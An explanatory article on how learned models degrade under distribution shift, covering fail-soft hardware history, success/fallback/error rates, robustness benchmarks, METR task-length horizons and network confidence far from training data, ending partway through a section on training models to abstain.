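# Graceful degradation of learned models outside their competence

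## What does it mean for a learned model to degrade gracefully?

A learned model degrades gracefully if, as its inputs become less like the examples it learned from, it does less useful work before it starts making confident mistakes. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from these examples, called its *training data*, rather than from rules written by a programmer. For example, to train a machine to read postcodes on envelopes, engineers show it many thousands of envelopes with the correct codes and adjust its internal numbers until its readings mostly match them. They then use it on new post.

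The envelopes a model reads in use always differ somewhat from those it was trained on. In December, for example, more of them have children's handwriting. A difference like this between a model's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use is a *distribution shift*. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it is unlike anything in the training data, such as an envelope addressed in Thai when every training envelope was in English.

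*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts shifts by what has changed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each stays the same, as with the children's handwriting. Under label shift, the mix of answers changes. A new housing estate might double the post for one district, while the envelopes for that district look the same as before. Under concept shift, the link between input and answer changes. If the post office redraws its districts, an ordinary envelope may belong in a different sack, and inspecting the envelopes will not reveal the change. Faulty data, from a dirty scanner for example, can also produce a shift. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate such faults from real changes in the population. They also warn that detecting a shift, such as the arrival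 of pink envelopes, does not show how it affects the model, and it may do no harm.

The machine gives each reading a number between 0 and 1, its *confidence* that the reading is right. Most classifiers compute this number with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each candidate's raw score and divides each result by the total. If the digit 7 scores 6, the digit 1 scores 2 and the other digits score low enough to ignore, the confidence in 7 is *e*⁶ / (*e*⁶ + *e*²), or about 0.98. The confidences for the ten digits always add up to one, so even when the machine is shown a Thai character, it divides all its confidence among the digits and leaves none for "none of these". A classifier has good *calibration* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 900 of every 1,000 readings at 0.9 are correct.

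When its confidence is low, the machine can leave an envelope unread, which is *abstention*, or pass it to a clerk or another model, which is *deferral*. *Fallback* is a broader term for any answer, controller or procedure that takes over when the main model can't be trusted. For example, the machine could sort by town name alone and leave the street to the local office.

### Broken parts and brittle rules

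Graceful degradation was first an idea about computer hardware. In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration wanted air traffic computers that would run around the clock at an affordable price, as Keeley (1967) recounts in *An application-oriented multiprocessing system*. IBM responded with the 9020. In *Design characteristics of the 9020 system*, Blakeney, Cudney and Eickhorn (1967) put the typical load at about 300,000 instructions a second and the speed of one computing element at about 160,000, so two elements carried the load and a third was kept as a spare. If an element failed permanently, the spare replaced it within thirty seconds and no function was lost, which they called "fail-safe" operation. Once the spares ran out, the system went "fail-soft". It shut out the broken element, then ran some functions more slowly or dropped the less critical ones. The encyclopedia.com entry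 *fail-soft* calls this reduced service "graceful degradation". By 1975 the phrase was established enough to be used in a title, *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems*, in which Borgerson and Freitas (1975) analysed how such computers still crash.

The designers had chosen the reduced service in advance. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, formalized this choice for programs. They arranged specifications in a lattice, an ordering from stricter to looser, and tied each one to a set of constraints. While the strongest set holds, the program meets its preferred specification. If the environment changes so that only a weaker set holds, the program may do things that the preferred specification forbids. This approach covers only the failures that somebody anticipated. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful degradation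 via versions*, observe that fault-tolerant systems rely on a failure model, typically a limit on how many parts fail at once, and that real failures sometimes violate it.

In artificial intelligence, the opposite of graceful degradation was brittleness. Expert systems, which dominated applied AI in the 1980s, stored their knowledge as if-then rules. A case slightly outside what the rules covered might match no rule, or match one meant for something else, and performance could drop abruptly from expert to useless. *Connectionism and the mind* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2002) lists brittleness and narrowness of domain among the problems that led researchers from rule systems to connectionism, the study of cognition through networks of simple linked units.

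Graceful degradation was one of the attractions of connectionist networks. Bechtel and Abrahamsen demonstrate it on a small network, built by the psychologist James McClelland, that stores the age, schooling, marital status and occupation of 27 members of two invented gangs. A description with one property wrong can still retrieve the right man. Damage to the network has a similarly mild effect, because each unit supplies only part of the output. Suppose four input units feed one output unit, and each contributes 0.25 towards a correct output of 1 when it carries the value it had in training. Removing one input unit lowers the output to 0.75, which is weaker but still in the right direction.

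Graceful degradation has limits even in distributed networks. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, found that a distributed network reproduced a pattern known from brain injuries, in which damage to both sides can be catastrophic even though the same total amount of damage to one side often does little. Engineers can still cultivate graceful degradation. Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, put every neuron of a small network on its own cheap microcomputer. They had trained the network with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training so that no single one becomes indispensable, and they report that accuracy holds with up to 15% of the neurons dead.

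The redundancy that protects a network from damage does not help it with an unfamiliar input. After damage, the surviving parts can make up for the loss because they hold overlapping information. When the input is unfamiliar, every part works, but the network lacks evidence about the right answer, and redundancy cannot supply it. Suppose the undamaged four-unit network receives a new pattern that matches the stored one on three units and has the opposite value on the fourth. The output is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the same blending that lets a damaged network recover the stored answer leads the intact one to give that answer too, even though the new pattern may belong to something else entirely.

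Larger networks have the same gap. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, argue that any prediction beyond the training data needs an assumption about how the truth continues there, and that ordinary networks make this assumption implicitly, through their architecture. One common type tends to extrapolate in a straight line to ever more extreme values, with no guarantee that its stated uncertainty will grow. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (2026) offers a rough parallel from graph neural networks, which learn from data arranged as nodes and links. Wrong labels in the training data hurt these networks far less than extreme distribution shift, which multiplied their mean squared error by between 48 and 316. Both disturbances affect data rather than hardware, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it does show that resistance to one kind of disturbance is little evidence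 of resistance to another.

### Dymond's definition

The modern sense of the phrase therefore needed its own definition. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021), a survey centred on computer vision, starts from the engineers' meaning and replaces lost parts with distance from the training data. It defines graceful degradation as optimising the drop in a model's performance as the model processes data further from its training distribution.

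Dymond then divides the methods into passive approaches, in which the model relies on what it has already learned, and active approaches, in which the model changes. Dymond's example is a drone that surveys a coastline after a tsunami and encounters a scene outside its expertise. In a passive approach, it might report its uncertainty and recommend that a person catalogue the area. It might try to name a type of vehicle from a description alone, which is zero-shot classification. Or it might give a coarser answer, recognising that land is flooded but not what kind of land it is. In an active approach, an operator labels the unfamiliar images and the model updates on them, engineers retrain the model for a new domain, or the model has been trained in advance to learn new tasks quickly.

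Whether a method is passive or active depends on what happens afterwards. A call to an operator is passive if the operator only deals with the image, and active if the operator's label goes back into training. Active methods also take time and need labels. The drone is still in the air until the update arrives, so an active system needs a passive one to decide what the drone does in the meantime.

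The word "performance" is the weak point in the definition. If it means accuracy, a drone that reports its uncertainty and a drone that invents an answer perform equally badly, because neither names the scene correctly. A usable measure has to distinguish declining to answer from answering wrongly. In the survey, Dymond argues that the problem with out-of-distribution errors is how they occur, above all with misplaced confidence. Dymond cites a game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, lost after predicting victory with high certainty until one pivotal move.

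### Success, fallback and error

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's performance with three rates, which also apply to any other system that can decline a case or hand it off. The success rate *S* is the share of cases handled correctly, the fallback rate *F* is the share handed to a safe alternative (including abstentions and deferrals), and the error rate *E* is the share handled wrongly. Every case counts toward exactly one rate, so *S* + *F* + *E* = 1.

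We can judge degradation by measuring the rates of success, error and fallback at each level of shift severity (distance from the training data). Success usually falls as the shift becomes more severe. Degradation is graceful if the error rate stays low because fallbacks replace the lost successes. Failure is brittle if errors rise suddenly past some limit without a warning that the system can act on.

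Suppose two models that read postcodes each sort 100 envelopes at four levels of distribution shift, from ordinary post to foreign mail. The numbers are invented.

| Shift severity | Reader A: success / fallback / error | Reader B: success / fallback / error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 / 4 / 2 | 94 / 4 / 2 |
| Mild | 85 / 12 / 3 | 85 / 5 / 10 |
| Strong | 60 / 36 / 4 | 60 / 6 / 34 |
| Extreme | 30 / 65 / 5 | 30 / 7 / 63 |

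A graph of success against severity would show the same curve for both machines. Each loses 64 successes between the first row and the last. Reader A leaves 61 more letters for the clerk and misdirects 3 more, while Reader B leaves 3 more for the clerk and misdirects 61 more. A test on ordinary post alone would have shown no difference between them.

A low error rate is not enough. If Reader A were unplugged and every envelope went to the clerk, its error rate would be zero at every severity, but the machine would be worthless. Arora and colleagues found that standard training methods can push a model into always falling back, so they compare models on both success rate and error rate. One model beats another if its success rate is at least as high, its error rate is no higher, and it does strictly better on at least one of the two. By that test, Reader A beats Reader B under every shift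 in the table. Neither Reader A nor the unplugged machine beats the other, because Reader A has more successes and the unplugged machine has fewer errors.

To settle that contest, we have to weigh errors against fallbacks. Suppose a letter in the clerk's tray counts as one unit of trouble and a misdirected letter counts as ten. Running a reader on 100 envelopes then causes *F* + 10*E* units of trouble, and switching it off causes 100. Reader A causes 24 units on ordinary post, 42 under mild shift, 76 under strong shift and 115 under extreme shift, where the post office would do better to switch it off. Reader B is already past that point under mild shift, at 105. Since the three counts add up to 100, the condition *F* + 10*E* < 100 reduces to *E* / (*S* + *E*) < 1/10. The sum *S* + *E* is the model's *coverage*, the share of inputs it answers, and the ratio is its *selective risk*, the error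 rate among those answers. Under extreme shift, Reader A misdirects only 5 envelopes in 100, but it sorts only 35, so its selective risk is one in seven, which is too high. The acceptable error rate depends on how much worse an error is than a fallback.

The arithmetic also assumes that the clerk makes no mistakes. Reader A sends the clerk 4 envelopes in 100 in the top row and 65 in the bottom row, and the increase comes all at once, in the week the foreign mail arrives. If a hurried clerk misdirects one in ten of these 65, another 6.5 letters go astray, more than the machine loses by itself. A case belongs in the fallback column only if the fallback is safe, and detecting trouble does not make it safe. Ziomek and colleagues stress that an OOD signal can show when to stop relying on a model but not what to predict instead. They add that their own method, which moves towards a chosen fallback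 as inputs grow stranger, does not make up for a badly chosen one.

A fallback can also be unsafe if it comes too late. *graceful degradation*, a page on the discussion site GreaterWrong, uses heart surgery as an example of a task that doesn't degrade gracefully, because a surgeon who has forgotten how to restart the heart has probably done worse than one who never operated. Declining is safe before the first incision but becomes unsafe soon after. Stopping halfway through a database edit can also be unsafe, unless the software can restore the earlier state. A driverless car's prescribed fallback is the minimal risk condition, a stable stop, but a car that stops on a railway crossing can be hit by a train.

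## How does accuracy fall as inputs move away from the training data?

An operator needs to know how far inputs can move from the training data before errors become common, so that a fallback is ready in time. Researchers measure this by increasing the shift in steps and plotting a model's accuracy at each step. In most of these tests the model must answer every input, so its fallback rate is zero and each percentage point of lost accuracy adds a percentage point of error.

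### Graded shifts

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They took test photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, and damaged them in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five severities. For each kind of damage, they added up a model's error rates over the five severities and divided by the same total for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The final score is the average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, a much stronger network from 2015, made about 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on undamaged photographs. It scored about 77 on ImageNet-C, which means its error rates on damaged photographs were about 23% lower than AlexNet's on average, roughly half its original advantage.

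Scores have improved a great deal since then. DINOv2, an image model that Meta released in 2023, scored about 28. Some of that gain may come from larger training sets. A set of more than a hundred million pictures probably includes many with fog or blur, so the damaged photographs are a smaller shift for a model trained on it than they were for ResNet-50.

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* that a total over five severities also doesn't show how accuracy declines as severity increases. A model with error rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% has the same total as one with 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40%, though the first makes fewer errors at the two lowest severities and more at the two highest.

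Damaged photographs also look artificial. Friedman and Chowers (2024) wanted realistic, adjustable shifts, so in *Control+Shift* they used an image generator, a program that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Similar lists give similar pictures. They trained classifiers on pictures from one region of the possible lists and tested them on regions that overlapped it less and less. They defined a shift's intensity as the fraction of the test region outside the training region. Nobody can measure that fraction for real pictures, so they also computed the average distance from a test picture to its nearest neighbour in the training set.

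Accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew, even when a person would hardly notice the change in the pictures. For many of the classifiers, the drop in accuracy was roughly proportional to the average distance. Training on randomly altered copies of the pictures slowed the decline, but accuracy still fell by around 10%. Doubling the number of training pictures from the same region made almost no difference, presumably because the extra pictures included nothing from outside that region.

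### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many models under the same shift, plotting each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. For several shifts, including new versions of standard photograph tests, satellite images from later years and wildlife pictures from new cameras, the points fell close to a straight line. A model's accuracy on familiar data therefore predicted its accuracy on the shifted data quite well, whatever its architecture or training set size.

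The line is straight only after a change of scale. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = *a* · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the shift. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is −1. A model with 98% accuracy on familiar data sits at about 2 on this scale, so the shift moves it to 1, which is 84%. A model with 84% moves from 1 to 0, which is 50%. The better model loses 14 points and the weaker one loses 34.

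Models that are more accurate on familiar inputs are usually more accurate on shifted ones too, but there are exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions of small photographs, and for a set of tissue slides in which the test slides came from a different hospital. Teney and colleagues reported in 2022 that the correlation can reverse on real data, so that the models that do best on familiar inputs do worse on shifted ones. They argued that earlier studies had missed such cases because of which models those studies compared. Some models also do much better on shifted inputs than the correlation predicts. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a wide variety of captioned pictures from the web, is much more accurate on several shifted versions of ImageNet than other models with the same accuracy on the original. Li and colleagues recount that later work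 traced this mainly to the diversity of CLIP's training data.

Even where the line holds, it ranks models under a single shift at a fixed strength, and it doesn't predict how any model's accuracy changes when that shift gets slightly stronger.

### Better under mild shift, worse under strong shift

Li and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits much like those on the envelopes. They made ten noisy copies of the set, each with slightly more random speckle than the last. They trained a pool of small networks on the clean digits and the faintest noise level, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed to help models cope with new conditions. Then they tested every network at every noise level.

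The networks that did best at a mild level were often significantly worse than others at a stronger one. The best networks at level 4 lost more than 10 points of accuracy on average at level 5, although the two levels look much alike. Among networks with ordinary training, the best at level 4 fell from 78% there to 48% at level 5 and 26% at level 6. Two of the special methods, CAD and Mixup, were nearly tied at level 4, with 94% and 93%, but by level 6 CAD had dropped to 59% and Mixup to 69%. The post office would have had no reason to prefer Mixup if it had tested its readers only up to level 4.

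Accuracy still fell in larger networks, but further from the training data. ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 97% at level 4, 84% at level 5 and 55% at level 6. Which training method worked better also depended on the network. A method called VREx beat ordinary training by 12 points at level 4 in the small network but trailed it by 33 points in ResNet-50.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause by mapping which parts of a digit each network relied on. A network with ordinary training relied on small local details. These identify a clean digit very well, but strong speckle noise destroys them and leaves the network with little information it can use. A CAD network relied more on the overall shape. The two were about equally accurate on clean digits, so measuring accuracy there would not have revealed the difference.

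These results conflict with the straight line less than they may seem to, because artificial corruptions were already among its exceptions and Li and colleagues deliberately included training methods that change what a network relies on. Their results do show that a model can lose the robustness it starts with. When they adapted CLIP to new tasks, it sometimes reached near-perfect accuracy on familiar inputs, but even a very mild shift of a kind rare in its original training could hurt it disproportionately, more than it hurt networks trained from scratch. Training for the worst case also doesn't always prepare a model for milder ones. Training on strongly shifted data sometimes protected a model against all milder shifts, but at other times it barely improved accuracy on them or reduced it.

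### Past the training length

Some declines are much more abrupt. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to count how often each symbol appears in a sequence. The training sequences had 50 symbols, drawn from a set of 32, and the test sequences had up to 400. The error rose sharply as soon as the sequences were longer than 50 symbols.

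One possible reason is that attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different positions, takes weighted averages, and an average doesn't preserve the number of items that went into it. One way to recover a count is to spread the attention equally over the *c* copies of a symbol, so that each gets a weight of 1/*c*, and have a later part of the network turn 1/*c* back into *c*. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the size of this later part must grow in proportion to the length of the longest sequence it has to handle. If the trained networks use anything like this method, they have learned to invert 1/*c* only for small counts, because a symbol appears 1.6 times on average in the training sequences, compared with 12.5 times in sequences of length 400.

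Accuracy on the same task can also fall gradually. When Yehudai and colleagues kept the length fixed and trained new networks on larger and larger sets of symbols, the error rose steadily, and larger networks stayed accurate up to larger set sizes. They also gave the task to four small language models, which had to answer immediately with a number. Errors grew with length in all four, but much more slowly in the two trained heavily on code, mathematics or artificial logic problems.

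Accuracy falls in a similar way on arithmetic. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), Kuo, Chayti and colleagues trained transformers to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 60. Ordinary transformers with 3 layers and with 60 layers both learned to add numbers of the lengths used in training, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer ones.

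Looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, sometimes stayed accurate on much longer numbers. But among training runs that performed similarly on short numbers, some stayed accurate far beyond 20 digits and others collapsed soon after. Average accuracy on long numbers had a standard deviation of 9 to 12 percentage points between looped runs, compared with less than one point for ordinary transformers. Kuo and colleagues reduced the spread by randomly varying the number of loops during training, although this sometimes led the runs to converge on a method that still failed on long numbers. An operator has to deploy one particular run, and its accuracy may fall more sharply than the average over runs.

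Part of a sharp drop in accuracy can come from the scoring. Kuo and colleagues count a sum as correct only if every digit is right. Suppose a model gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently. It then gets 0.99²¹, or 81%, of 21-digit answers right and 0.99⁶¹, or 54%, of 61-digit answers. If its accuracy per digit falls to 95% on the longer numbers, a fairly small change, it gets only 4% of those answers right. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the counting result, because Yehudai and colleagues measured how far each count was from the truth, relative to the expected count, and the error still jumped.

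### Where current models stand

The largest current models were trained on so much text and so many images that outsiders cannot tell how far a given question is from the training data. Researchers therefore vary something they can control, such as the details of a question or the length of a task.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Within a family, they changed names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture while keeping the task equally hard. They ran each question six times on 18 models, without tools, and used the results to estimate how often a model would succeed under increasingly strict requirements.

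| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All four tries on all four questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on a single try, but by 29 points when every try has to succeed. These models fail less often in ordinary use than the absolute rates suggest, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. Still, 95% of the failures were wrong answers, and nearly all the rest were refusals and cut-off replies.

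About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, usually by misjudging a position or miscounting objects. More reasoning helped little with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score on the strictest measure rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved a familiar puzzle instead of the one it was given. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after a change to the riddle had made that answer wrong. The four-unit network in the previous section made the same kind of mistake when it gave its stored answer to a new pattern.

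METR, a research nonprofit, varies the length of the task. It gives AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and take many steps, a set of mostly software tasks, and measures how long skilled people need for each one. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. In the notation of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the curve amounts to

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

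where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how steeply success falls. The agent succeeds with probability *p* on tasks of length *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*). Take an agent with *h* = 8 hours and, to keep the sums easy, *β* = 1. It succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than five minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

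METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new tests also include tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did worse. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that the models designed useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The length of software task that models can manage in METR's tests is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent can be trusted with other kinds of work.

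The horizons themselves are uncertain. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR then had few tasks long enough to test the model. METR has since added longer tasks, but the times humans take to complete the tasks are also a source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change the doubling time.

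Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises at a constant rate with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. On tasks like these, an operator who cut the limit on task length from 30 minutes to 5 would give up a lot of work and gain little reliability.

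### What a smooth average hides

A curve like METR's, which appears to show an agent gradually becoming less reliable as tasks get longer, can arise even when no single case declines gradually.

An ordinary image classifier makes this easy to see. Once its training is over, it gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture, so each answer is simply right or wrong. Take 100 envelopes and smudge each of them a little more at every step. One becomes unreadable to the machine at the second step, another at the ninth. If each envelope *i* has its own severity *sᵢ* at which the answer flips from right to wrong, the success rate at severity *s* is the share of envelopes whose flipping point lies beyond *s*:

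*S*(*s*) = share of envelopes with *sᵢ* > *s*.

If the flipping points are spread out, the curve slopes gently, even though each envelope goes from right to wrong in one step. If many flipping points lie close together, the curve drops sharply. This is a simple explanation for the abrupt cases above. Noise destroys the local details of most digits at about the same level, and every sequence longer than 50 symbols passes the training length at the same point. In real cases, an answer may flip back under more noise, but the average can still be smooth.

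Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their chance of success on each task could in principle decline gradually. Repeating the same task shows whether it does. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length. If it has a 50% chance on every task, six runs of the same task will all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time, whereas if it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, the six runs will always agree.

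Actual results fall between coin tosses and fixed outcomes, and are often closer to fixed outcomes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The correlation between two runs of the same task measures how fixed the outcomes are. It equals the variance of the tasks' own success rates divided by *S*(1 − *S*), where *S* is the average success rate, and is 0 for coin tosses and 1 for fixed outcomes. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, the correlation would be two thirds. Across all the systems in their data, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs all agreed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent,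 with the success rates that the usual curve predicts, they would have all agreed in about 60% of cases.

*Humanity's First Exam* reports a similar pattern for newer models. GPT-6 Luna, the weaker model, answers 85% of questions correctly at least once in four tries, but only 61% every time. For GPT-6.2 Astra the two figures are 97.9% and 97.5%, so it gets about 2% of questions wrong on all four tries and gives a mix of right and wrong answers on only 0.4%. An operator who runs a question several times and looks for disagreement will therefore catch many of Luna's errors, but may catch few of Astra's, unless Astra's wrong answers differ from one another.

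A model can also fail one question and pass similar ones. When one of the twelve best models failed any of the four questions in a family, it usually failed only one. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong. That question produced 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three together produced 11. Testing a model on a similar question would have given no warning, and neither would human judgement of difficulty. Kelly and colleagues found that models scored slightly lower on questions that all four human testers had solved (89%) than on those that one tester had missed (93%).

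An operator can still use a curve to plan. If the post office knows how strongly its December mail has shifted and has tested its reader on similar mail, it can estimate how many envelopes will be misrouted and decide whether to switch the reader off. It should be wary of extending the curve even one step past the last severity it tested, as the noisy digits show.

The curve gives only the probability that the reader will get the next envelope right. Suppose the reader gets 60 in 100 right under the current shift and the post office wants fewer errors. If it sends every second envelope to the clerk, the success, fallback and error rates become 30, 50 and 20%. This halves the error rate, but it also halves the success rate. The selective risk is still 40%, because the envelopes sent to the clerk are, on average, no harder for the reader than the ones it keeps. If the post office could tell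 in advance which 40 the reader would get wrong and send only those to the clerk, the rates would be 60, 40 and 0%. To do that, it needs a signal that differs between the envelopes the reader gets right and those it gets wrong. The first signal to try is the reader's own confidence.

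## Does a network's confidence fall along with its accuracy?

The postcode reader's confidence is a useful signal only if it falls when the reader's accuracy does. Two results seem to conflict on whether this happens. According to a 2018 theorem, a common type of network becomes almost certain of its answer if its input is extreme enough. In experiments published in 2023, networks usually became less certain as their inputs became stranger.

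### Certainty far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved the theorem for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

For any input, some units output zero and the rest pass on their totals. While this pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so it computes one affine function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A network with *n* units has at most 2ⁿ such patterns, so the input space divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own affine function. Every region is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

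Now multiply an input *x* by a growing number *a*, which traces a straight ray outwards. The ray can't leave a region and return to it later, because the line between the two visits would have to lie inside the region. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must at some point enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the score for class *k* is

*fₖ*(*ax*) = *a*(*vₖ* · *x*) + *bₖ*,

where *vₖ* holds the weights for that class in the final region and *bₖ* is a constant. The class with the largest *vₖ* · *x* pulls ahead of the others by an amount that grows in proportion to *a*, and the softmax function turns a growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

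Suppose there are only two classes, and their scores along a ray are 2*a* and *a* + 1. The first class leads by *a* − 1, so the confidence in it is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a*−1)). This is 0.5 at *a* = 1, 0.88 at *a* = 3 and 0.98 at *a* = 5. At *a* = 10 it is 0.9999, although the training data may contain no input near that size.

The theorem covers almost every ray. It can fail if two classes have identical weights in the final region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, doesn't help. It divides all the scores by a constant, and dividing them by 2 in the example only moves the point where confidence reaches 0.98 from *a* = 5 to *a* = 9. Refusing to answer when confidence is below a threshold also fails, because the network's confidence on these inputs is above any such threshold.

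In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each unit responds only to inputs close to a stored training example. When an input is far from every stored example, every unit outputs a value near zero and the confidence spreads evenly over the classes.

Pixels in a photograph have a maximum brightness, so their values can't grow indefinitely as the theorem requires, but Hein and colleagues found that this limit gave little protection in one test. They brightened images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. On each of four datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%. The theorem applies more directly to measurements without a natural limit. If a network expects parcel weights in kilograms and someone enters them in grams, each weight is 1,000 times too large.

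### Drift towards the best constant guess

In most of their experiments, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed the opposite. As inputs moved away from the training data, the networks' predictions drifted towards one fixed output. This output was close to the best guess that a network could make without looking at the input at all, which Kang and colleagues call the *optimal constant solution*:

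*c** = the *c* that minimises (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*c*, *yᵢ*),

where the *yᵢ* are the *N* correct answers in the training data and *L* is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For an ordinary classifier, the best constant guess is the frequency of each class. If all ten digits are equally common in training, it gives each of them a confidence of 0.1. For a network that predicts a number and pays a penalty equal to the squared error, it is the average of the training answers.

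Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. In one they added artificial corruptions to small photographs, and in another they blurred pictures of faces. They showed sketches and artistic renditions of objects to a network trained on ImageNet photographs of the same objects, and clip art to one trained on product photographs. Two datasets contained unfamiliar subtypes of familiar animals or objects, one contained skin lesions from patients in another country, and one contained Amazon reviews by new customers. The reviews are weaker evidence than the rest because Kang and colleagues kept only those that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data.

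To measure the shift, Kang and colleagues trained a simple model to tell the training inputs from the test inputs. The shift score was this model's average confidence that a test input came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the model separates them perfectly. Across the datasets, higher scores went with predictions closer to the constant guess. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score can be high even for inputs the network should handle well. For example, a test set of envelopes from a single training district would score high because it is easy to tell from the full training set, although the reader should handle it well.

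They traced the drift to the network's internal signals. Training tunes each layer's weights to respond to the limited set of directions in which signals from familiar inputs vary. Signals from an unfamiliar input lie partly outside these directions, so they shrink as each layer passes on less of them. Suppose the scores of 6 for the digit 7 and 2 for the digit 1, which gave a confidence of 0.98 in the first section, shrink to a tenth of their size. Scores of 0.6 and 0.2 give a confidence of only 0.60, even if we ignore the other eight digits.

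When the signals vanish, the network's output depends only on its biases, which are the same for every input. Kang and colleagues set the signals in a late layer to zero and found that the output was close to the best constant guess. Some of their networks predicted both a number and a margin of uncertainty around it. The margin grew with the shift, which ruled out the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink.

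The drift has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to fool a classifier, the internal signals grew and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. The same happened when they added speckle to the pictures of faces, although blurring the faces had produced the usual drift. The network estimated age, and its estimates were higher for speckled faces. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

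### Making caution the default

If a network drifts towards a fixed output on strange inputs, its designers can try to make that output safe. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The system then took the action with the highest predicted reward. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the probability *p* of being right satisfies *p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.8.

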